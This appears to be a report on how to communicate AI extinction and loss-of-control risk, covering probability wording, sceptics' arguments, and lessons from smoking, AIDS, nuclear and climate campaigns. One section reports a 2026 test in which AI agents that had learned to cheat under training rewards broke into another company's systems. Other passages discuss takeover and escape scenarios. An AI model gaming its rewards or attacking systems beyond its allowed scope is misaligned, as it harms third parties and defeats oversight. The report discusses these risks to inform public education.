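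In November 2026, Paul Christiano made a similar-sounding but far stronger claim. He told a lecture audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). This covers the rest of their lives, not a few years. Heart disease caused 22% of American deaths in 2025, so for his claim to hold, the risk from AI would have to be roughly that high, more than a hundred times the risk Barnes's claim requires.

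In September, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of human control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI Yönetim Kurulu Üyesinden Korkutan Uyarı*, a Turkish report. He told his audience that any such number was someone's subjective opinion, not based on a model or a set of similar past cases. He also compared the risk of a takeover to a coin flip, but only for a case in which companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Rob Wiblin states this condition once in his introduction to the lectures, then leaves it out when he talks about driving the risk "down from 50%".

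### What people hear in words and numbers

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

David Budescu and colleagues (2014) gave lay readers in 24 countries sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. They tended to interpret both "very likely" and "very unlikely" as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their interpretations were more accurate when the sentences also gave the numerical range beside the words.

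Warnings about AI often omit numbers or attach vague language to them. Geoffrey Hinton said that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He may have meant that he agreed with the estimate or only that he wouldn't rule it out, but the word "reaffirm" in the headline implies that he agreed.

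Percentages can mislead people as well. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. Some thought it would rain for 30% of the day, or in 30% of the area. A campaign that quotes "a 10% risk from AI" should likewise say what outcome it means and by when.

Frequencies, such as "10 in 100", are usually easier to picture than percentages, but they can make the same risk seem worse. Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor (2000) asked mental health professionals whether to discharge a patient. 41% refused when told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit violence, but only 21% refused when told that the patient had a 20% chance of doing so. Frequencies suit patients and tornadoes because there are many of each, but there is only one human species, so "10 in 100" would have to refer to imaginary worlds.

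### Scales for likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and US intelligence agencies both assign number ranges to their probability words, but their scales differ. The IPCC calls a 40% chance "about as likely as not", while US intelligence agencies call it "unlikely".

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
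| About as likely as not, or roughly even | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

Both also rate their confidence, meaning how good the basis for a judgement is. The IPCC bases this rating on the amount and quality of the evidence and on how far experts agree. Confidence is separate from likelihood, because a judgement can be firm about the odds but weakly supported, or the reverse. In January 2025, for example, the CIA judged that COVID-19 was more likely to have come from research than from nature, but with low confidence. Repeating that judgement without the confidence rating makes the case sound much stronger than it is.

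A similar statement about AI might be "The typical researcher in the largest survey puts the risk at 10%, but confidence in this number is low." A campaign should be wary of using the scales' words without the number, because a 10% chance of extinction counts as "very unlikely" on both scales. That is correct but could lead people to dismiss the risk.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries and international organisations, describes the disagreement without putting numbers on it. According to the passage quoted in The Irish Times, some experts consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, and others consider them implausible. This wording is fair to both groups, but readers can't tell how large each group is, or whether "plausible" means 1% or 40%.

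Partly for this reason, people with opposite views can cite the same series of reports. In her 2025 interview, Barnes summarised what was apparently the first edition as a scientific consensus that the risk was "very plausible". An October 2026 Bloomberg editorial, published in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, cites the series as evidence that such scenarios are far from an expert consensus. The editorial is closer to the 2026 wording, but the lack of a consensus that something could happen doesn't mean experts agree it is impossible.

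### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Campaigners may be able to admit how little anyone knows without losing much of their audience's trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as unemployment and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Giving a numerical range barely reduced their trust in the number or its source. A vague verbal statement, such as that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower, reduced trust more, though the effect was still small.

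These experiments are good evidence for giving ranges, as METR does when it estimates that progress at Anthropic has sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3. They are weaker evidence about extinction, because they concerned measured quantities, whereas experts disagree about whether the danger of an AI catastrophe exists. In a 2020 review of earlier experiments, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that numerical ranges usually did no harm, but that news of disagreement among experts often had negative effects. A campaign may therefore lose some people's trust by reporting the dispute, but it would probably lose more if they later found out that it had hidden the dispute.

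### What false alarms do

People may start to ignore experts who keep warning of disasters that don't arrive. The best evidence on this comes from tornadoes, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people in areas where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher.

A later study is more reassuring. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. They had little idea of the false alarm rate in their own county, and the actual rate did not predict whether they said they would take shelter. The two studies measured different things, though, and people may not do in a storm what they say they will do in a survey.

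Stating the probability of a risk seems to help people respond to warnings. In experiments by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. After many false alarms, they trusted the advice they were given less and followed it less often. When the forecast included the probability of freezing, they followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

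A warning of a 10% risk can be accurate even if nothing happens, since nothing should happen nine times out of ten. People can learn this from tornado warnings because they receive many of them, but they may hear only one or two warnings that extinction could happen by a particular date. Many will probably remember "by the end of the decade" and forget "could". A campaign can reduce the loss of trust if the date passes safely by saying in advance that extinction probably won't happen by then, and by naming earlier events that would make it more or less worried.

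AI researchers have already made some forecasts that turned out wrong. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model, fearing misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics can fairly cite both cases. But the mathematics forecasts from the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, so the record doesn't show that experts always exaggerate.

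Forecasters also change their minds, and Christiano's views have become much more urgent. In 2023 he gave a 15% chance that by 2030 AI would be able to build a vast structure around a star, and a 40% chance by 2040. Patel called these "relatively modest timelines" in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. By late 2026 Christiano saw a one-in-three chance, on the current path, of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026). The two forecasts concern different events, so the change is hard to measure. Forecasters should revise their estimates as evidence arrives, but a campaign that quotes only the latest number hides how quickly the forecast has changed.

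### The sceptics' case

Many sceptics accept that AI is dangerous but reject the claims about extinction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that people who warn of extinction are sincere but wrong, and that their warnings make AI less safe. In an earlier essay, they argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of past ones, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. There are no past cases of extinction caused by AI and no accepted theory for predicting it, so stating the risk as a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement.

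Christiano concedes the point about past cases. He would presumably reply that governments have to act under uncertainty anyway, and that doing nothing also assumes something about the risk. That argument justifies precautions that are useful across a wide range of estimates, such as outside testing, but not a policy that makes sense only if the true figure is 10% rather than 0.1%.

Sceptics also say that nobody has explained how AI would kill everyone. A GZERO Media columnist complains that when interviewers pressed Coxon for details, he mentioned a new virus or attacks on infrastructure, which could cause a crisis but not end civilisation. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News that assembling a virus requires the right sequence, temperature and order, and one mistake ruins it. Someone would then have to manufacture and spread it.

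A 2025 study of extinction scenarios by the research organisation RAND found that the world has too few nuclear warheads to kill everyone, but that an AI might do so by secretly producing powerful greenhouse gases. The essayists in Breakthrough Journal, who have spent much of their careers disputing environmental predictions of doom, ask why an AI that could secretly take over enough industry to make those gases couldn't build more warheads instead.

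People who fear extinction answer that a superintelligence could find methods humans haven't thought of, or trick a person into doing the laboratory work. A chess beginner can't say how a grandmaster will beat him, but he can predict that he will lose. The analogy holds only if AI becomes that superior, which sceptics doubt. The objection about detail is also much weaker against catastrophes short of extinction. Breakthrough Journal itself says that extinction is the wrong standard, because an AI-enabled nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions would be unthinkable too.

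Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world slowly, leaving time to adapt. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that systems for predicting crime or insurance risk still mostly use decades-old statistical methods, partly because institutions distrust models they can't understand. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both their forecast of slow change and their view that people can control advanced AI without aligning it. Slow adoption in courts and hospitals would limit some dangers, but it would offer less protection against an AI that escapes its developer before any customer has used it.

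The sceptics give a less frightening explanation of the 2026 incidents. Breakthrough Journal notes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had learned to cheat because training rewarded it, and that OpenAI had given them impossible tasks in a poorly secured test environment without standard safeguards. The essay compares such tests to flying a prototype aircraft until something fails. The Bloomberg editorial adds that known security practices, such as continuous monitoring, could prevent similar incidents.

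This explanation largely fits what METR and Redwood Research found, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. Researchers who worry about loss of control also expect it to come from training that rewards the wrong behaviour. The agents attacked a real company, which a test pilot should never do. A leading company had also failed to apply the known practices.

GZERO Media suspects a commercial motive as well. It argues that AI companies benefit from sounding powerful before they sell shares, and that a slowdown might suit them while they struggle to pay for data centres. This could explain some executives' warnings, but not those of people such as Barnes, who has no AI company to promote. GZERO also lists earlier panics about printing, radio and television, but those technologies all turned out fairly safe, so the list can't show how often such fears are justified.

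The argument most relevant to campaigners is that warnings of extinction crowd out better ones. AI as Normal Technology observes that the agents' attacks in the summer received far less coverage than Coxon's resignation. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that governments spend much too little on preventing disasters. They cite a 2019 estimate that most countries could prepare adequately for pandemics for $1–2 per person a year, and note that governments never carried out most of the recommendations from at least 11 expert panels. They even think the possibility of swarms of AI agents disrupting the whole internet deserves serious study. They argue that AI amplifies existing dangers, and that the remedy is stronger defences against those dangers rather than better-behaved models.

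It is uncertain whether the crowding out is real, because Coxon's resignation also led senators to ask about the attacks by AI agents. But the sceptics' remedies would help against several dangers that worry the other side.

### A statement both camps could accept

Someone who expects extinction and someone who considers the idea speculative could agree on what a survey found, that experts disagree, and which precautions are sensible in either case. Neither would accept a statement that presented 10% as a fact or treated the risk as science fiction. A campaign could say:

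> Experts disagree about whether AI could wipe out humanity or permanently take control from us. In a large survey of AI researchers in late 2024, the typical answer was a 10% chance of one or the other. Only about one in ten of the researchers contacted replied, and the figure is based on judgement rather than measurement. Some experts think the risk is far lower, some think it is much higher, and some think nobody can sensibly put a number on it. Some dangers are already here. In July 2026, during one company's test, hundreds of AI agents broke into another company's systems. People on both sides support independent checks on the most powerful AI and stronger defences against cyberattacks and pandemics.

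## What did earlier mass education campaigns achieve?

Governments and broadcasters have warned whole populations about smoking, AIDS, nuclear war, terrorism and climate change. Most of these campaigns changed what people knew or how much they worried, but fewer changed what people did. Those that did usually told people a simple way to protect themselves and repeated it for years. The effects are hard to measure because a national campaign reaches nearly everyone at once, so there are few people who missed it to compare with those who saw it.

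### Smoking

On January 11, 1964, the US Surgeon General, Luther Terry, released a report in which ten outside experts concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who believed that smoking caused cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968. Smokers could reduce their risk by quitting, but behaviour changed less than beliefs at first. Cigarette consumption per adult fell by about 3.5% in 1964, according to government figures, but more than half of that drop had been reversed by 1966.

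The next campaign began in 1967, when a legal complaint led the Federal Communications Commission to apply the Fairness Doctrine to cigarette advertising. The doctrine required American broadcasters to cover both sides of controversial issues, so stations had to donate airtime for anti-smoking messages, roughly one for every three cigarette adverts. Cigarette consumption per adult fell by about 7% between 1966 and 1970. A new law removed cigarette adverts from television and radio in January 1971, and most of the free anti-smoking messages disappeared with them. Consumption then rose by about 4% over three years.

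This pattern suggests that the messages worked, although cigarette packets had also carried a health warning since 1966 and many states had raised tobacco taxes. The review *Studying the Effects of Alcohol Advertising on Consumption* reports that several statistical studies all found that anti-smoking messages reduced consumption. According to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*, the television campaign also influenced poorer smokers, who had responded little to newspaper stories about cancer in the 1950s. The economist Kenneth Warner estimated in 1977 that single events such as Terry's report had small, brief effects, but that Americans would have smoked 20% to 30% more in 1975 without the years of publicity and the policies that accompanied it. His estimate depends on how fast smoking would otherwise have grown, which nobody can observe.

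In 2000 a non-profit paid for by the tobacco companies' legal settlement with the states launched "truth", a television campaign for people aged 12 to 17. Its adverts showed rebellious teenagers exposing how tobacco companies marketed cigarettes and hid the harm, so a viewer could refuse to smoke without feeling obedient. Smoking among school students fell from 25.3% to 18.0% between 1999 and 2002. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues (2005) compared areas that received different amounts of the advertising and attributed about 22% of the fall, or 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign.

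*Cost and Threshold Analysis of the FinishIt Campaign to Prevent Youth Smoking* repeats a later estimate that the "truth" campaign kept more than 450,000 young people from smoking over four years. Cigarette prices also rose sharply after the settlement, so researchers have to use statistics to separate the campaign's effect from that of higher prices. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* warns that most studies of such campaigns survey people only once or ignore those who drop out.

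Anti-smoking campaigns are a poor model for a campaign about losing control of AI. By 1964 researchers had been comparing the death rates of smokers and non-smokers for years, and every smoker could reduce the danger to themselves by quitting, but a person who stops using a chatbot is no safer from a superintelligence. Campaigners could more easily copy the "truth" adverts, which attacked the conduct of tobacco companies. They would need to change the message, because tobacco companies had denied a danger they knew about, whereas several heads of AI companies describe the danger openly and keep building AI.

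### AIDS

Britain's AIDS campaign had three messages, set out in the Department of Health and Social Security's *Problems Associated with AIDS* (1988): have fewer sexual partners, preferably a single faithful one; use a condom if unsure of a partner; and do not inject drugs or share equipment. The government spent about £8 million on public education in 1986–87. On January 12, 1987, it began delivering a leaflet to every household, with television adverts urging people to read it. In March, a minister told Parliament that the government had sent 20 million leaflets and received 41 letters of complaint (Hansard, 1987).

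Rates of infections that show up quickly are a better test of a campaign than public awareness. *Assessing the impact of national anti-HIV sexual health campaigns* (Nicoll, Hughes and colleagues, 2001) examined records from sexual health clinics in England. During the campaigns of 1986–87, new cases of gonorrhoea fell by 81 per 100,000 men and 43 per 100,000 women, and rates of genital herpes also fell. People had probably changed their sexual behaviour, since the campaigns could not have reduced gonorrhoea in any other way. The campaigns also frightened some people who were not infected. Clinic visits by people who needed no treatment rose by 47 per 100,000 men and 58 per 100,000 women.

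The leaflets can't explain all of the change in behaviour. Four days before the delivery began, health secretary Norman Fowler told a conference that infectious syphilis among men in England had already fallen by about 40%, which he considered good evidence that knowledge about AIDS could change behaviour (Fowler 1987). Gay men had changed their behaviour well before the national campaign. Their rate of new HIV infections fell sharply in the early 1980s, which Nicoll and colleagues attribute to awareness and self-help among gay men in 1983–84.

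It is unclear how gay men in Britain learned about safer sex before formal health education began. Hilliard, Jenkins and colleagues (2007), in *Informal knowledge transfer in the period before formal health education programmes*, searched eight British newspapers from April to June 1983 and found 50 articles about AIDS. Only seven explicitly mentioned sexual transmission, and none gave specific advice on safer sex beyond having fewer partners. *Gay News* did not print clear advice until February 1984. The researchers also found no organised campaign among gay men, so they suspect that the knowledge spread through conversation, travellers returning from the United States and a BBC documentary that people discussed in pubs and clubs.

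The effects did not last for everyone. HIV diagnoses among gay men stayed at about 1,300 to 1,400 a year after 1987, and several other sexually transmitted infections rose substantially after 1995.

In 1988, the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) sent a brochure called *Understanding AIDS* to every household in the United States, on orders from Congress. The health secretary said at the launch that it "cannot mince words", according to the Los Angeles Times' *National Mailing Readied for Candid AIDS Booklet*. In the brochure, the CDC described how people caught HIV and how to avoid it, and gave a telephone number for questions. Davis, a member of the CDC's AIDS education staff, puts the cost at $25.5 million for 126 million copies, or 20 cents each, in an account also titled *Understanding AIDS*.

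The mailing reached a large audience, but public knowledge about AIDS rose only slightly. At least 60% of adults remembered receiving the brochure, and about 80% of those read some of it. From May–June to August 1988, the share of Americans who knew that a virus caused AIDS rose from 58% to 64%, and the share who knew that an infected person could look healthy rose from 42% to 47%. News coverage and other campaigns could explain part of these gains.

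Some people appear to have acted in response. HIV testing was 38% higher than in the same period a year earlier, though the number of testing sites had also grown. Attendance at counselling and testing clinics rose by 83% in June across the states that reported figures, but about half of those states saw no change. The CDC's hotline received 270,902 calls in five weeks, or about one for every 400 households. Experts had expected 1% to 6% of recipients to call or write, and the CDC had made the hotline number less prominent because it feared getting more calls than it could answer.

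The CDC did not fully measure whether people had safer sex. *Public Acceptance of the Surgeon General's Brochure on AIDS*, a survey of 2,000 adults by Gerbert and Maguire, also measured mostly approval of the brochure. Among people who remembered it, 85% considered it a good use of government money. Only 50% of adults in the areas with the most AIDS remembered receiving it, compared with 60% elsewhere.

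There is stronger evidence of a change in behaviour from Switzerland, where the "STOP AIDS" campaign promoted condoms for years. Françoise Dubois-Arber and colleagues (1997) found that the share of people aged 17 to 30 who always used condoms with casual partners rose from 8% in 1987 to 56% in 1994. The increase is too large to dismiss, although there was no comparable population without a campaign and people may exaggerate their condom use to interviewers.

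Conversations between friends helped protect gay men from AIDS by spreading precautions, but an AI campaign could not repeat this because people have no similar precaution to pass on. People had also seen others die of AIDS, while no one has seen an AI catastrophe. The comparison works better for an engineered pathogen, since households would again need clear advice about how an infection spreads.

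### Nuclear war

*Protect and Survive* came closer than the other campaigns to telling families how to survive the end of their society. The British government prepared the booklet and accompanying television films in the 1970s for use in a crisis, but published the booklet in 1980 after the press became interested. It told householders to build an inner refuge from doors and heavy materials, store food and water for 14 days, and stay inside to avoid radioactive fallout.

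The instructions were specific, but critics ridiculed them because a refuge made of doors would be useless near an explosion. The historian E. P. Thompson responded with the pamphlet *Protest and Survive*. Membership of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament grew from a few thousand to roughly 100,000 in about five years. The booklet may have helped recruit members, though NATO's decision in December 1979 to station American cruise missiles in Europe was probably more important. The government never delivered the booklet to every home, so nobody knows how many families would have followed its advice. The episode is a reason for AI campaigners not to invent household precautions for a disaster that households could not survive.

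The American network ABC broadcast the film *The Day After* on November 20, 1983. About 100 million people watched Soviet missiles destroy Kansas City and survivors sicken in nearby towns. The film offered no precautions and ended with text expressing hope that nations would find a way to prevent such a war.

Before-and-after studies of The Day After, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, found smaller effects than many people had predicted. William Adams and colleagues polled Americans by telephone before and immediately after the broadcast and found almost no change in opinions about nuclear policy. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman (1985) found that the film mainly affected how much people thought and worried about nuclear war. Such studies can miss part of the effect, because newspapers had discussed the film for weeks before the first interviews, and people who did not watch it heard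 about it from those who did.

Trippenbach and colleagues nevertheless list the film among those that succeeded in mobilising the public, citing a 1989 study of its effect on viewers' attitudes. The study is weak evidence of mobilisation because it measured attitudes rather than action. The film may have had more influence on President Reagan, who saw it in October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles. But he had disliked nuclear weapons before he saw the film, and the treaty also needed a Soviet leader willing to sign it.

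The film's large audience is hard to reconcile with the argument by Trippenbach and colleagues that people avoid messages about their own death. They reply that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and millions remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. There are no such images of an AI catastrophe. This reasonably explains why so many people watched the film, but it would also explain why their views changed so little, because they already knew that nuclear war would be terrible.

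Campaigns against nuclear weapons resemble campaigns about AI risk in that only governments could remove the danger, but the target of their demands was different. Governments owned the warheads, and a treaty could specify how many to destroy, whereas private companies build the most advanced AI. Many voters find these companies' products useful, and there is no agreed numerical limit that would make people safe.

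### Terrorism alerts

In March 2002 the US government introduced a colour-coded scale of the terrorist threat, running from green (low) through blue, yellow and orange to red (severe). It was meant to guide police and other agencies as well as inform the public. The national level was always yellow or orange. Officials raised it to orange five times between September 2002 and December 2003, usually with little detail about what might happen or where.

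Officials mostly advised the public to stay alert. In February 2003 they also suggested keeping plastic sheeting and duct tape to seal a room against a chemical attack. Some hardware stores sold out, and the homeland security secretary then had to ask people not to start sealing their homes.

Researchers found that terrorism alerts affected politics and policing. Robb Willer (2004) calculated that President Bush's approval rating rose by an average of 2.75 points in the week after a terrorism warning, though other news could have caused some of the increase. Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok (2005) found that crime in Washington fell by about 7% on days of high alert. They attributed the fall to extra police and found that a drop in tourism did not explain it. The alerts therefore seem to have been more effective at directing police than at advising citizens.

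Nobody could measure whether the US colour-coded terrorism alert system prevented attacks, because when no attack followed an alert, extra security may have stopped one or there may never have been a plot. A government task force concluded in 2009 that many people were indifferent to the system and that public confidence in it was worryingly low. In 2011 the government replaced the colours with alerts that describe the threat, recommend steps, name the affected places where possible and expire on a stated date.

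A colour code for AI risk would probably repeat these problems. Officials could not say what people should do differently at orange, and would have trouble justifying a return to green. The code would also have an even weaker basis than the terrorism warnings, which concerned a kind of attack that everyone had seen on September 11, 2001, and that could happen within days.

### Climate change

Climate campaigners have often publicised the fact that about 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, because many people think scientists are more divided than this. Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed in 2015 that learning about this agreement acts as a "gateway" that makes people more likely to believe in human-caused climate change and worry about it, which then increases their support for action.

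In an experiment with 1,104 Americans, researchers asked people to estimate what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, showed some of them the 97% figure and asked again. People who saw the figure raised their estimates. The researchers found small links between higher estimates and belief in climate change, worry about it and support for action. In 2019 they reported similar results with 6,301 people.

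Dan Kahan disputed this interpretation in a 2017 reanalysis of the first study. He argued that people who saw the message did not become significantly more supportive of action than those who did not. In his view, they had learned the number in the message, and the rest of the supposed causal chain came from correlations among attitudes that people already held. Van der Linden's team replied that the message increased support indirectly, through belief and worry, which could happen even if its direct effect was too small to detect.

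Other experiments suggest that any effect on support is very small. Tatyana Deryugina and Olga Shurchkov (2016) gave Americans similar information and found that it increased their belief in human-caused climate change but not their support for policy decisions or their willingness to donate money. A 2024 study led by Bojana Većkalov tested the message on 10,527 people in 27 countries:

| Outcome | Effect of the consensus message (*d*) |
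|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 |
| Beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05, possibly zero |
| Support for public action | No direct effect |

A second version of the message added that scientists agreed climate change was a crisis. It worked no better than the first.

These experiments isolate the effect of the message better than any study of smoking or AIDS campaigns, because researchers chose at random who saw it. But most participants read the message once and answered questions minutes later. A slogan that people hear from their friends for ten years might have a larger effect, or people might stop noticing it.

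AI campaigners cannot cite a consensus like the 97% of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing global warming. That warming has been measured, whereas AI researchers disagree about a disaster that has not happened. Campaigners could instead publicise the AI Impacts survey, in which 72% of researchers wanted more work on AI safety. This could correct a misperception if the public thinks researchers are complacent, but the climate experiments give little reason to expect that it would lead people to demand a law.

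### Why some campaigns changed behaviour

Four conditions seem to matter, but the cases differ in too many ways to prove which one made the difference. The ratings below are judgements.

| Campaign | Clear personal action | Repeated for years | Trusted source | Supporting law | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Large but slow |
| AIDS | Yes | In some countries | Mostly | Little | Probable |
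| *Protect and Survive* | Yes, but implausible | No | No | No | Not measured |
| *The Day After* | No | No | Disputed | No | Little evidence |
| Colour code | No | Yes | Less over time | Some | Mainly among police |
| Climate consensus | No | Yes | Depends on politics | Varies | Little evidence |

People can respond quickly to advice they are able to follow. Putting babies to sleep on their fronts increases the risk of cot death, and Hilliard and colleagues describe parents who stopped doing it. In one English region, the share of babies in this position fell from 37% to 19% between 1989 and 1990, before the national campaign began in December 1991. The change cost parents nothing, and they cared intensely about the result.

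Small changes in wording can make advice easier to follow. After testing a draft of the American AIDS brochure, the CDC replaced "avoid IV drugs" with "avoid sharing needles", which a person with an addiction might be able to do. It also described risky behaviour instead of risky groups, because many people who injected drugs did not consider themselves addicts. An AI campaign could improve its advice about hacking or fraud in similar ways.

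Repeating a message costs money, and politicians may cut funding once a campaign seems to have worked. Florida's "truth" campaign, which came before the national one, had a $78 million budget in 1998. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* reports that lawmakers had cut this to $1 million by 2003, although the campaign had been particularly effective at reducing smoking among young people. When Minnesota ended its youth campaign in 2003, the share of teenagers who did not firmly rule out smoking rose from 43% to 53% within about six months. An AI campaign that depends on a few donors or one dramatic resignation could fade just as quickly.

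The CDC took unusual care in choosing a messenger, asking focus groups about four officials who might sign the brochure, including President Reagan and Surgeon General C. Everett Koop. Both were popular, but people considered Koop more credible because he was a doctor. *General Population* (Wellings, 1994) found that professional health bodies ran the AIDS campaigns in Norway and Switzerland with little controversy. Ministers who took charge themselves, as in Britain, relied more on advertising agencies, which tended to judge success by how many people remembered an advert.

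An industry can be a particularly bad messenger. According to *Effective approaches to public engagement with global health topics*, anti-smoking adverts by the tobacco company Philip Morris made young people more likely to smoke later. AI companies' educational materials about AI risk may not have the same effect, but an independent evaluator should test them before a school or broadcaster uses them.

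Law probably explains more of the long decline in smoking than advertising does. *Effectiveness of tobacco control television advertising in changing tobacco use in England* examined the years 2002 to 2009, when England also banned smoking in enclosed public places. When people saw an average of four more anti-smoking adverts in a month, cigarette consumption was about 1.8% lower the next month. Consumption fell by 10.7% over the whole period and would have fallen by an estimated 9.5% without the adverts, so television advertising accounted for about 11% of the decline.

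This calculation may give the adverts too little credit, because it treats smoking laws as a separate cause. Voters who had heard for decades that smoking killed people were presumably more willing to accept a ban. For the most severe AI risks, nearly all of a campaign's benefit would have to come through laws in this way, so an evaluator who looked only for changes in personal behaviour would miss it.

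## Which messages about AI risk have been tested, and what have campaigners tried?

Warnings about AI can change people's opinions within an hour, but there is much less evidence about which warnings lead people to act. Researchers have mostly measured opinions right after people read or heard a message, and campaign groups have mostly counted views and signatures. Campaigners disagree about whether to start with human extinction or with more immediate harms, such as lost jobs.

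### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and the UK.

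Three groups of participants each saw five news headlines with short introductions. One group read only about existential risks, one only about immediate harms and one only about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

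| Effect of the existential headlines on | Earlier experiment | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (*p* < 0.01) | +0.25 (*p* = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (*p* < 0.01) | +0.12 (*p* = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (*p* = 0.37) | +0.07 (*p* = 0.71) |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (*p* = 0.051) | +0.11 (*p* = 0.67) |

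Here *p* is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as good evidence of an effect.

The headlines about existential risk made people see AI as somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. One experiment found a drop of 0.42 points in how serious people thought those harms would be, but a larger one three weeks later did not, so the drop may well have been chance. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they saw.

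The experiments have two main weaknesses. The control group read nothing, so any alarming news about AI might have had some of these effects. Survey respondents can also rate every danger highly, whereas newspapers have limited space and regulators have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found that, in the wider debate, attention to present harms had not fallen and in some cases had grown. The complaint about distraction therefore has little evidence to support it, though it has not been tested on the people who allocate money and staff.

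### What longer warnings do to beliefs

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after an event at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising common objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

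The mean estimate of the risk rose by about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. The median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which overstates the change because the bands were wide and a few people moving up one band was enough to shift the median.

The event had the largest effect on the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The newcomers also became noticeably more confident in their estimates after about an hour with one main speaker. This is not clearly a success for public education, because the question divides researchers and the survey did not check what the newcomers had learned. The study also had no comparison group, the audience had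 chosen to attend, and Soares co-wrote the paper.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards they took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The evidence for the loss of faith was strong, with results about 37 times more probable if faith had changed than if it had not. But the researchers could not tell whether readers had become more worried about losing control of AI. The group was small, and the questions about control were different before and after, which may have hidden a real change. Still, a frightening text may turn people against AI in general without clearly teaching them about the danger it describes.

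The main experiment involved 718 other people, who read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems. Some versions used human-like language, such as "how they think", and others used plainer phrases, such as "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little difference to readers' opinions. Campaigners would therefore probably lose little by avoiding human-like language, although the experiment did not vary the wording of the Doomsday packet.

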